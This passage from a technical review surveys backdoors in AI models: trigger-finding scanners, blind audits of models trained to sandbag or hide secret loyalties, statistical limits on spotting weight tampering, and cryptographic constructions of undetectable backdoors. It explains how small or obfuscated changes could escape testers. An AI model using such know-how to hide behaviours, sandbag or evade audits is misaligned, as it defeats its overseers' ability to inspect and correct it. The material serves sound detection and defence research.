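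1. Give the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, and let it continue in 510 different ways. The output often includes whole poisoned examples.
2. Find the strings that recur in this output.
3. Add pieces of these strings to ordinary prompts and look for three signs of a trigger: the model processes the piece almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its next words become more predictable, and its answer changes a lot.
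4. Test the ten best candidates, and flag the model if any of them changes its behaviour enough.

Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, with small changes, in models of up to 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeat a fixed phrase and 5 of 6 that write insecure code, and flagged none of 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the false alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, by the exact version of the rule of three (95% confidence).

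They also tested two earlier scanners on the fixed-phrase models. BAIT looks for the payload instead of the trigger. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token of an answer, assuming that a backdoored model given the payload's first token will complete the payload without the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that after any other first token, the continuations should vary from prompt to prompt. ICLScan plants a dummy backdoor through examples in the prompt and checks whether the model picks it up unusually easily. To use ICLScan, the tester has to know the payload.

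| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Memorisation scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

The memorisation scanner works without prior knowledge of the trigger or the payload, but it assumes that the trigger is a fixed string and that the model has memorised examples containing it. It doesn't need the whole string. In the smallest Gemma models, a single token of the five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could prevent this by training the model to ignore inputs that only nearly match the trigger.

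Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorisation when they applied this scanner to a backdoor of their own. Their method, in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, does not require the model to have memorised its poisoned training data. It trains a public model to copy the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, then looks for other prompts on which the two still disagree. One of their models quoted Voldemort when a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. That model and its copy disagreed by 204 standard deviations more on triggering prompts than on ordinary ones, and by 3.7 more on prompts that nearly matched the trigger.

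The near misses matter most to a tester who doesn't know the trigger, since a general set of prompts is more likely to contain them than the trigger itself. The method assumes that the public model is clean and that some test prompts are close to the trigger. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of close prompts among their 5,180 test prompts, reasoning that any large collection would contain similar ones. They mainly measured how high the relevant prompts ranked, which doesn't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a clean model.

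### Blind audits

In an auditing exercise, one group plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it without being told what it is. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to admit to it. An AI agent questioned each model at length and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue.

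The agent reliably found behaviours such as flattery and self-promotion, which appear in many ordinary answers and so have a high exposure. The training method mattered too. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of runs on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped little on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the agent would report one in a model that has none.

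*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute exercise in which human auditors looked for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on tests to hide an ability. The red team prepared five models. Two did badly on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were benign but had distracting habits such as using double negatives. The blue team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three benign models.

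The sandbaggers were underperforming in the tests that the blue team saw, but this was hard to recognise because the red team had trained them to imitate a weaker model. In a second phase, the blue team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training on a single correct worked example restored every sandbagger's full performance, but similar training sometimes improved benign models too, and the team still classified only two of the five models correctly. With so few models and one blue team, the exercise can't give reliable error rates.

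*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) varied how much auditors knew about models trained to favour a particular party, the principal. Auditors using five fixed sets of black-box tests detected nothing until they knew who the principal was, even when they knew the condition that activated the loyalty. When an automated auditor knew the principal, human readers found loyal behaviour in 40% of 20 conversations with the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model. They also found loyal-looking answers in 70% of conversations with the version without this training, so an auditor relying on these counts would have suspected the wrong model.

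## What inspection of the weights can and cannot reveal

A black-box audit can miss a backdoor if nobody types the trigger, but anyone who downloads the model has the weights, which encode all of its behaviour. Inspecting them might reveal the backdoor if it uses too much of the model's capacity or changes the weights in a way that training without a backdoor wouldn't.

### A backdoor takes up almost no room

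A trigger of five tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes 75 bits to write down. A payload of 100 characters, enough for a command containing a web address, takes 800 bits. The model also has to detect the trigger and act on it, but a coding agent can already read file paths and write commands.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured how much a model can store by training GPT-style models on random sequences of tokens, which contain no patterns to learn. Any improvement in a model's predictions of those sequences must come from memorising them, and the size of the improvement gives the number of bits stored. As the dataset grew, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

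At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 4 billion parameters can hold about 14 billion bits, so a backdoor of 1,000 bits would take up one part in 14 million.

Other estimates differ, but not by enough to matter here. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter when a model sees each fact 1,000 times in training, and 0.7 bits after the weights are compressed to four bits each. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives the usual range as 2 to 4 bits. A test with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave about 0.8 bits. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies understated how capacity grows because they trained too briefly and tuned too little. In their one-layer models, the width needed to memorise random facts grew only as the logarithm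 of the number of facts, up to about 50,000 facts. This excludes the table of token vectors, which they counted separately and which grew with the number of facts. Even at 0.7 bits per parameter, the 4-billion-parameter model could hold nearly three million such backdoors.

Developers train large models on far more text than the models can memorise, so their capacity is probably full and a backdoor has to displace something they have learned. Losing one part in several million of that wouldn't show up on a benchmark, which is consistent with the nearly equal scores of the clean and poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained.

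### A square root law for weights

Suppose honest training gives each of n weights a known expected value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance v. (Here n counts weights, not documents.) An attacker adds a change of length r in a random direction that the tester doesn't know, so the squared changes to the individual weights add up to r².

The tester can subtract the expected values and add up the squares of what remains. For an honest model this sum is nv on average, with a standard deviation of v√(2n). The attacker's change raises the average by r², which in standard deviations is

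r² / (v√(2n)).

So the change becomes detectable when its squared length reaches about v√n. No other test does better, because when every direction is equally likely, the likelihood ratio depends only on the total length of the deviation, which the sum of squares measures.

Chi-square divergence gives the matching limit. For a hidden change with many possible directions, 1 + χ² is the average of e^(r²ρ/v) over pairs of possible changes, where ρ is the cosine of the angle between them. Two random directions in n dimensions are almost perpendicular, with ρ typically around 1/√n. The average is then at most e^(r⁴/(2nv²)), the relative entropy is at most r⁴/(2nv²), and Pinsker's inequality gives

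false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1 − r²/(2v√n).

For a model with 4 billion weights, √n is about 63,000. The table measures everything in standard deviations of the noise in one weight.

| Squared length of the change | Length of the change | Typical change per weight | False alarms and misses, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 v√n | 112 | 0.18% | 47% |
| v√n | 251 | 0.40% | 36% |
| 4.65 v√n | 542 | 0.86% | 5% |
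| 10 v√n | 795 | 1.3% | 0.02% |

An attacker can therefore change every weight by about 0.4% of that weight's noise before the sum of squares provides much evidence of the change. In a model four times as large, the squared length of the total change could be twice as great at the same risk of detection.

The deviation is hard to detect almost entirely because the tester doesn't know its direction. A tester who knew the direction could measure along it alone and detect a deviation of length 3.3 with 5% errors, compared with 542 in the table. A tester with a list of a million candidate directions could detect a deviation of length about 7.

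A change this small can still have a large effect on the right input. For a single artificial neuron with 4,000 incoming weights, the limit v√n allows a change of length 8. If an input points in the same direction as the change, the change shifts the neuron's output by 8 times the standard deviation of the noise's contribution, so such an input can serve as the trigger. An unrelated input is nearly perpendicular to the change, so its output typically shifts by only an eighth of that standard deviation.

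The tester also has to know the noise level v to within about 0.002%, because a random change of length r is practically indistinguishable from extra noise of variance r²/n in every weight. If the tester knows v only to within 1% either way, an attacker may be able to hide a change with a squared length of 80 million v, about 270 times the squared length that would give 5% errors if v were known exactly. The warden listening for a covert radio signal has the same problem when the background noise is uncertain.

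Real weights are not independent Gaussian draws around known values. Two honest training runs that start from different random numbers can end with very different weights, so a tester knows much less about honest weights than this calculation assumes. On the other hand, a real backdoor can be concentrated in a few weights rather than spread evenly over all of them, and those few may stand out individually.

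### Comparing a model with its original

If a tester has the original weights and expects the suspect model to be an exact copy, there is no noise, so v is zero and a change to even one weight proves tampering.

If the suspect model is supposed to be a fine-tuned version of the original, legitimate fine-tuning would also change the weights, and the tester can't tell how much of the difference comes from it. The difference consists of billions of small numbers, and someone still has to work out what they make the model do. The comparison also can't reveal a backdoor that the original already contained.

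### Models that look alike must also behave alike

The distance between honest and tampered weights also limits what a hidden backdoor can do. Consider any statement that is true or false of a model's weights, even if nobody could feasibly check it. An example is "some input of at most 20 tokens makes this model run a script from an outside server, whatever else the user asks for". Let A be the set of all weight settings for which the statement is true. By the definition of total variation distance, the probability of A can't differ between honest and tampered models by more than that distance. If the statement is true of every tampered model, then

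share of honest models for which it is true ≥ 1 − TV.

If the distance were 0.05, at least 95% of honest models would also have such a trigger. The attacker would have learned where one trigger is, but would hardly have made the model more dangerous than an honest one.

The argument also works in reverse. If only 1% of honest models have such a trigger, the distance is at least 0.99. A tester could try every input of up to 20 tokens and flag the model if any of them worked. That test would have a 1% false alarm rate and no misses, but with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens it would take about 10^90 trials. So a behaviour that honest models lack is always detectable by an observer who has unlimited computing power and knows how honest models are distributed. An attacker who wants to add one must rely on real testers lacking that computing power or knowledge.

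This fits the impossibility theorem of Pichler and colleagues, whose undetectable attack produces a backdoor no more often than honest training does.

The argument helps a tester more when the behaviour is rarer in honest models. Morris and colleagues note that people can coerce language models into producing almost any string, and Hughes and colleagues found random tokens that made models answer harmful requests. If the hidden behaviour is only answering a harmful request, nearly all honest models may have a trigger for it. Running a script from an attacker's server whenever a file path contains a company's name is much more specific, and the clean agents that Hu and colleagues tested never did it.

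### Backdoors hidden by the cost of finding them

The black-box construction of Goldwasser and colleagues runs a small signature checker alongside the original classifier. The checker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its digital signature. A valid signature is the trigger, and it makes the checker take over the output. On all other inputs the backdoored classifier agrees with the original, so both get the same results on any accuracy test. Someone who sees several triggered inputs still can't make a new one.

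This works with any classifier. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) describes a version for images that stores the message and signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels. The classifier is unchanged, and a separate checker swaps the predicted label when the signature is valid.

The guarantee no longer holds when the tester can see the weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) points out that the checking logic is then visible. A tester who finds it knows that something is hidden and may work out the payload, but still can't produce a valid trigger.

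Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box constructions have no separate checker. One uses a network with a single hidden layer of random weights that training does not change. In a network without the backdoor, each neuron's incoming weights vary equally in all directions. The attacker draws them with slightly more variance along a secret direction that has only a few non-zero entries. Shifting an input slightly in this direction then affects many neurons at once and can change the classification.

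To detect the backdoor, a tester has to notice that the weights vary too much in some unknown sparse direction, a problem called sparse PCA. With 1,000 inputs and a direction that has 31 non-zero entries, there are nearly 10^59 possible sets of positions for those entries. Computer scientists believe that no feasible method succeeds when the extra variance is small enough, mainly because sparse PCA is linked to the planted clique problem, which is to find a group of points, all connected to one another, added to a random network.

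The other white-box construction uses random Fourier features, a method that also starts from random numbers. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with those numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore suggest that the customer could supply the randomness, or that several servers could generate it jointly. This helps a customer who is only renting computing power, but it is much harder to apply when the provider also decides how to train the model.

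An undetectable backdoor may not be useful. Bogdanov and colleagues report that in the Fourier construction, someone without the key can feasibly find stronger manipulations than the key provides.

### Obfuscated language models

In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues extended white-box undetectability to a class of neural networks and language models. They used indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can feasibly tell which of two programs was scrambled if both are the same size and always give the same outputs. Their method converts a network into a circuit of logic gates, adds the backdoor, scrambles the circuit and converts it back into a network.

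Bogdanov and colleagues describe two limitations. Obfuscation of this kind is still far too inefficient for practical use, and the proof compares the backdoored model with an honest model that also contains a scrambled circuit. Anyone who found a scrambled circuit in an ordinary language model would immediately be suspicious.

In the same year, Draguns and colleagues instead used cryptographic modules to build backdoors into transformer language models. Someone who has the weights still can't feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor. But Eggen and colleagues note that this falls short of full white-box undetectability, which would also require hiding that the model has a backdoor.

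### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't confirm

Of the constructions here, only the one by Bogdanov and colleagues has a statistical guarantee. The trainer generates a fixed random first layer with a secret built into it. The layer has Gaussian weights and compresses n input numbers to m outputs. The secret is a pattern z of n plus and minus ones that the layer maps to nearly zero, so its owner can add z to any input and barely change the layer's output.

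Honest random layers nearly cancel some patterns too. Let N be the number of patterns that a given layer nearly cancels. The dishonest trainer draws a layer from those that nearly cancel the chosen pattern, and a layer that cancels twice as many patterns has twice as many chances of being drawn, so

probability of the layer when tampered / probability when honest = N / average N.

The chi-square divergence is the variance of this ratio, which equals

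(average of N²) / (average of N)² − 1.

If every layer cancelled the same number of patterns, this would be zero and tampering would change nothing. So the proof has to show that N hardly varies between layers.

The average of N² counts pairs of patterns that the same layer cancels. Two random patterns have a small correlation ρ, typically about 1/√n. If an output nearly cancels one of them, its probability of cancelling the other rises by a factor of at most 1/√(1 − ρ²). Over m outputs, the factors multiply to about 1 + mρ²/2, which averages 1 + m/(2n). The chi-square divergence is then about m/(2n), and the total variation distance is of order √(m/n). The full proof also handles the rare pairs with high correlation, which adds a logarithmic factor.

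A simple test shows that this can't be improved by much. Near-cancellation removes one direction of variation from each output's weights, so the sum of squares of all mn weights falls by about m. That sum has a standard deviation of √(2mn), so it falls by about √(m/(2n)) standard deviations. This is the square root law for weights again, with squared length m and limit √(mn).

Suppose the layer has 10,000 inputs and 100 outputs. Planting the secret pattern lowers the sum of squares of its million weights by 100 on average, but that sum has a standard deviation of about 1,400, so the test wrongly flags 48.6% of honest layers and misses 48.6% of altered ones. A tester with unlimited computing power could find the secret pattern by trying every possible pattern, but this would not show that someone had planted it, because honest layers contain such patterns too.

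The backdoor's strength is the smallest difference in output that anyone without the secret can feasibly achieve between two different inputs, divided by the difference that the secret gives. This ratio grows roughly as 2^(n/m), divided by √(nm) and by a factor for how unevenly the later layers stretch distances. In the example, 2^(n/m) is about 10^30, and dividing by √(nm) leaves about 10^27. The backdoor's strength depends on the hardness of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), which also underlie new encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers.

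The theorem requires whole-number inputs from a limited range and later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. It doesn't apply if a later layer reduces the number of dimensions, as happens in most ordinary classifiers.

The experiments are small. In a layer with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted pattern gave an output of length 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the shortest output found by any of three search algorithms had length 0.03. That gap is much larger than the theorem guarantees for a layer of this size. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that the statistical guarantee no longer covers such strong cancellation, because layers without a planted pattern rarely contain it, though they think it may still be computationally undetectable.

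They also trained a network whose first layer had 784 inputs and 256 outputs on small pictures of clothing. For those sizes, 2^(n/m) is only about 8, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, and the sum-of-squares test would already bring each error rate down to about 42%. They present this experiment as a proof of concept.

The backdoor produces colliding inputs, which the model barely distinguishes. This could make a security system miss something, for example. But the owner can't choose an arbitrary payload, for the reason given in the total variation argument. Honest networks of this type already have colliding inputs, so the tampering doesn't have to add a new behaviour.

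### Two attacks on trained image classifiers

Two papers from May 2026 describe attempts to put undetectable backdoors in the kinds of networks people train in practice. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* starts from a trained image classifier and alters its last, fully connected layers. It adds a faint signal along secret sparse directions, plus random noise to hide the signal.

Nobody knows the distribution of honestly trained weights, so the proof instead compares the backdoored model with the same classifier after adding only the noise. If sparse PCA is hard, no feasible test can tell the two apart once the layers are wide enough, even if the tester has the classifier's original weights. The noise is weak enough that it should almost never change a prediction, so the researchers argue that any sound detector must accept the noise-only model as clean. It would then have to accept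 the backdoored model too.

Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training does not produce the noise-only model. This is a serious weakness in practice, because a tester could flag every model that contains added noise. The tester would wrongly flag noise-only models, but hardly anyone distributes those. Spotting the noise would be trivial for a tester who had the original weights.

The experiments covered three types of network and three image collections. The trigger worked on 61% to 99.6% of images, depending on the combination of network and collection. For each combination, the researchers ran three existing detectors on ten backdoored and ten noise-only models. The absolute difference between the shares flagged in the two groups averaged 0.12. Chance alone would make this average positive, and a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16. These detectors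 therefore did about as well as guessing, but the result is little evidence about detectors that nobody has tried.

A tester with labelled images who knew what accuracy to expect could identify many of these models more easily by measuring their accuracy. The backdoor lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 9.1 percentage points, whereas adding only noise changed it by at most 0.2. On photographs of house numbers, one type of network fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. The vision transformers lost at most 1.4 points and would be harder to detect this way. The theorem describes what happens as the layers become very wide, and the networks tested are evidently not wide enough for its guarantee to hold.

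Eggen and colleagues instead use a direction the network has already learned for separating two classes, such as ships and trucks. They strengthen this direction near the output and search for a small change that pushes the image along it. The direction isn't random, so a tester can estimate it and the sparse PCA proof doesn't apply. They conjecture that detection is still infeasible in practice, because trained weights already contain many strong directions and nobody can tell which are natural.

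In tests on 16 combinations of network, image collection and pair of classes, the trigger succeeded in 85% to 100% of cases. Neural Cleanse, a standard detector that searches for unusually small triggers, flagged none of the backdoored networks. The same triggered images also worked on the clean networks in 0% to 96% of cases. Where that rate was high, the backdoor adds little to a weakness that clean networks already have, so there is little to detect. Where it was low, the backdoor adds a response to the trigger that the clean network lacks, and a tester who knew the distribution of clean networks might be able to recognise the change.

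But their threat model assumes that the tester can't train clean networks for comparison, so the protection comes largely from the tester's ignorance of the clean distribution. A better-equipped tester could learn more about that distribution.

### How far the results reach ordinary language models

None of these proofs shows that someone can hide a chosen payload in the weights of an ordinary transformer language model. The statistical guarantee needs a first layer of fixed random numbers, whereas language models normally learn the vectors that represent their input tokens. The white-box proofs of Goldwasser and colleagues also need random weights. The obfuscation result covers language models, but only ones that no honest developer would build. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* includes a vision transformer, but alters only the layers after the transformer and leaves open whether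 suitable triggers exist for language.

The black-box result applies most broadly, because an attacker can add a signature checker to any model. This attack is a real threat to customers who see only a model's answers. For an open model, the attacker would also have to hide the checker in the weights.

These backdoors can be hard to find even without a proof that they are undetectable. Backdoors from poisoned data have no cryptographic protection, and researchers have recovered some of their triggers from model weights. But a tester has no description of honest weights to compare against, and training even one clean copy of a large model is expensive. The total variation argument implies that a payload absent from honest models must leave evidence in the weights, but it doesn't establish what that evidence looks like or how much computing it takes to find.

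## Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A monitor that checks live requests only has to recognise the trigger when one contains it, whereas a tester with only the weights has to search for the trigger.

Complexity theory gives one measure of how much harder it is to find a trigger in advance than to recognise it when it arrives. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers image classifiers in which the trigger is a small patch that forces a chosen class. A tester has to decide whether any patch exists that puts every image carrying it in that class. For networks of a standard type, this problem is complete for a complexity class thought to lie beyond NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Even a tester who guessed the right patch would have to rule out exceptions among all possible images. A monitor checking one live input doesn't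 have to search through patches or images. It only has to determine whether an untampered model would have given the same answer.

### A game with a random trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) turn this into a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The players use functions that output yes or no for each input, which is like reading a model's output one bit at a time. The functions all come from a fixed class, such as those a network of a given design can compute.

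1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance supplies the trigger x*, a random draw from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, and it may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives the original function with a fresh random input, or the backdoored function with the trigger. The defender can inspect the function, run it on random inputs, and then accept or reject the input.

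A defender can win half the time by guessing. The attacker may change the function in any way that stays within the limit ε, so the game covers tampering with weights as well as data poisoning.

The random draw in step 2 severely restricts the attacker, but without it defence would generally be impossible. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that agree almost everywhere and use an input on which they differ as the trigger, and the defender would have no way to tell which function was the original.

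It also matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger. Suppose each function in the class answers yes to exactly one string of 20 bits and no to the other million or so. If the attacker could see the trigger first, they could let f say yes only to the trigger, then remove this backdoor instead of adding one, by letting f* say yes only to some other random string. The two functions would differ on just two strings. Whichever way the coin landed, the defender would receive a function with a random yes-string and an unrelated random input, so no amount of computing power would help them tell the two cases apart.

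In the actual game, the attacker has to choose f first. The trigger is then almost certainly a string for which f returns no, so f* has to return yes for it, and only one function in the class does. The defender can reject any input that gets a yes, and will wrongly reject about one honest input in a million.

### VC dimension

How well the defender can do in general depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if its functions can label them with every possible combination of yes and no. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters.

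For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, and each function outputs yes inside one interval and no outside it. An interval can contain both 3 and 7, either one alone, or neither, so the class shatters this pair. But no interval can contain the smallest and largest of three numbers without the middle one, so the VC dimension is 2. The functions with a single yes-string have a VC dimension of 1, because none of them outputs yes for two strings.

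A class with a higher VC dimension takes more random examples to learn, roughly in proportion.

### Relearning the function and taking a vote

Let d be the VC dimension. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability at least

1 − 15dε,

and that an attacker can hold any defender to at most

1 − ½(d − 1)ε,

except that guessing always wins half the time. The defender's confidence can therefore approach 1 exactly when the backdoor changes a fraction of inputs much smaller than 1/d.

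The defence tries to work out what the original function would have answered, although the defender may have only the backdoored one:

1. Run the given function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs and record its answers.
2. Learn a new function from these examples alone, and use it to predict the answer for the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with fresh examples.
4. Reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the given function's answer.

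The two functions differ on at most a fraction ε of inputs, so a sample of this size has at most a one in five chance of including an input on which they differ. If it includes none, every answer matches the original function's, so the learner is in effect studying the original. A larger sample would give the learner more information but would be more likely to include altered answers.

Voting corrects the errors caused by altered answers, which get into different samples independently and, with enough repetitions, almost never spoil a quarter of the votes. It doesn't correct errors on inputs that are hard to predict from any sample of this size, because all the votes may be wrong together. The proof uses a learning method from 1994 that mispredicts a random input with probability at most d/m after seeing m − 1 examples. This gives a false alarm rate of at most 2d/m and a miss rate of at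 most 4d/m, plus a term that the defender can make as small as they like by adding votes. With d = 100 and ε at one in a million, m is about 200,000, so the limits are 0.1% and 0.2%.

The attacker's side of the theorem uses a set of d inputs that the class shatters. If every combination of answers on that set is equally likely, the answers on the other inputs reveal nothing about the answer on the trigger. Flipping that one answer therefore produces a function that looks as plausible as the honest one.

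Christiano and colleagues also analyse a defence that works without relearning the function from scratch. The defender picks a random function close to the given one, with closer functions more likely, and checks whether the two agree on the suspicious input. This needs only one draw, but the bound on its error is larger by a logarithmic factor.

The learner's guarantee is an average over random inputs, but real attackers pick their triggers, and the guarantee fails if they pick an input that is hard to predict. Christiano and colleagues, who did the work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), were interested in deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training and badly once it finds signs that training is over. ARC's post *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* acknowledges that such a trigger wouldn't be random either, and adds that relearning a model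 from scratch could produce the same deceptive behaviour again.

### Rare triggers are easier to recognise

A backdoor with a rare trigger is hard to detect before release because test inputs are unlikely to contain the trigger, but in the game that rarity helps the defender. The table compares the two settings for a class with a VC dimension of 1,000. The error is the probability that the defender loses the game.

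| Share of inputs altered (ε) | Tests for a 95% chance of including one | Error of the voting defence, at most | Error an attacker can force on any defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50% (guessing) | 50% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 15% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 0.0015% | 0.00005% |

A relearned copy of a function may well reproduce a backdoor that alters one input in 1,000, because the altered inputs can look like part of the function's normal behaviour. If the backdoor alters only one input in a billion, it is an isolated exception that the copy almost certainly lacks, so their outputs differ as soon as the trigger arrives.

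For a simple enough class, testing and monitoring can complement each other. A million tests would probably expose any alteration that affects more than about one input in 330,000, assuming the tester would recognise the payload on seeing it. For rarer alterations, the voting defence has an error of at most 4.5%.

### The guarantee for billions of parameters

ARC takes the VC dimension of a neural network to be similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the theorem then guarantees an error below 5% only if the backdoor alters fewer than one input in 1.2 trillion, and each round of relearning would take about 240 billion examples. If the backdoor alters between one input in 330,000 and one in 1.2 trillion, neither a million tests nor the theorem gives the defender that guarantee.

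The known bounds make matters worse. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers*, show that the VC dimension of a transformer with W parameters, L layers and inputs of T tokens can grow roughly as

L · W · log(TW).

*Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) had shown that the factor L appears in simpler networks too. With 4 billion parameters, 36 layers and 32,000 tokens, the expression comes to about 7 trillion, using base-2 logarithms and ignoring an unknown constant. The backdoor would then have to alter fewer than one input in 2,000 trillion. At a billion requests a day, ordinary users would accidentally trigger a backdoor at that limit about once in 5,500 years.

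These figures apply only to a simplified transformer, in which each position attends to just the highest-scoring earlier positions. For ordinary transformers, which spread their attention over all earlier positions, *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (Dooley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows only that the VC dimension grows at a rate somewhere between T and T⁴, where T is the input length. For 32,000 tokens, T⁴ is 33 trillion times T.

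VC dimension measures the worst function a network could compute, but training usually finds much simpler ones. ARC points out that the voting defence relies on actual learning, so it would do better than the bound wherever learning does. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a company name that appears in one request in 100,000, but it doesn't show that a monitor must fail.

### Defenders with limited computing power

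The learning method in the proof takes exponential time, but a faster one works if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. This means that a polynomial-time program can, with high probability, learn a function that is right on nearly all inputs. Christiano and colleagues use the faster learner in the vote to prove that every such class is also efficiently defendable.

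General programs are a different matter. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can defeat every feasible defender when the class contains all logic circuits of polynomial size. The construction works like this:

- The original function is a pseudorandom function, whose answers look like coin tosses to anyone without its secret key. The attacker scrambles it with indistinguishability obfuscation, the technique behind the obfuscated language models.
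- After seeing the trigger, the attacker "punctures" the key. The punctured key works on every other input but gives no clue to the answer on the trigger.
- The attacker writes the wrong answer for the trigger into the program and scrambles everything again.

Scrambling hides the special case, and puncturing keeps a defender from telling that its answer is wrong. The functions differ on only one input, yet no defender with feasible computing power can recognise the trigger noticeably better than by guessing. Rarity therefore stops helping such a defender once the class of functions is rich enough. Someone with the original key could detect the trigger at once, and ARC suggests that information about how a model was trained might help a defender in a similar way.

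Decision trees show that defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about individual bits of the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. When inputs are uniformly random, a leaf k questions deep receives a fraction 2^(−k) of them. The defence is to reject the suspicious input if the leaf it reaches is too deep.

To see why this works, suppose the trigger reaches a leaf j questions deep in the original tree and k deep in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both of these leaves, and such inputs make up at least 2^(−j−k) of the total. That share can't exceed ε, so if ε is tiny, at least one of the leaves is deep. It is probably the one in the backdoored tree, because the attacker chose the original tree before the random trigger arrived, and a tree with a limited number of leaves sends few inputs to very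 deep ones. With 1,000 leaves and a target of 99% confidence, the defender would reject any input that reaches a leaf 17 or more questions deep. This works for any ε below one in 10 billion.

The check takes about as long as running the tree once, while any learner needs many examples. Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. They also give an example, found by Thomas Read, in which a crude version fails. Two logical formulas, one of them backdoored, disagree on a single input. On random inputs, every gate in the backdoored formula receives each possible pattern of inputs at least one time in eight, so a monitor that checked each gate separately would detect nothing unusual when the trigger arrived.

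### An open question and a partial answer for poisoned data

Drawing on this work, the UK AI Security Institute asks in its research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, whether any natural class of functions is efficiently defendable but not efficiently PAC learnable. Christiano and colleagues found an artificial class, made of random functions. Any two of these functions differ on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no permitted backdoor, but nobody can learn them efficiently. Decision trees don't settle the question because they may be efficiently learnable. The researchers suggest shallow logic circuits as a candidate, and the question appears to still be open.

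Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, later considered a narrower case, in which attackers can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. Each label indicates whether its example should set off the payload. If training on those labels installs the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training to recover the rule that separates triggers from other inputs. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model this way, so these attackers can't use the obfuscated construction.

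Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's rose together when the secret behind the rule was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when the rule was cryptographically hard. But the defender needs examples already labelled as triggers, which the operator of a newly deployed model lacks. The result also doesn't cover attackers who optimise the poisoned texts themselves or edit the weights.

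*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that for some kinds of task, a defender can correct a model's answers without detecting a trigger or a backdoor. If the true function f is linear, for instance, f(x) equals f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. The defender can pick r at random and ask the model for f(x + r) and f(r) instead of f(x), and neither query is likely to contain the trigger. Few tasks given to language models have this kind of structure.

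### Watching a model's internal activity

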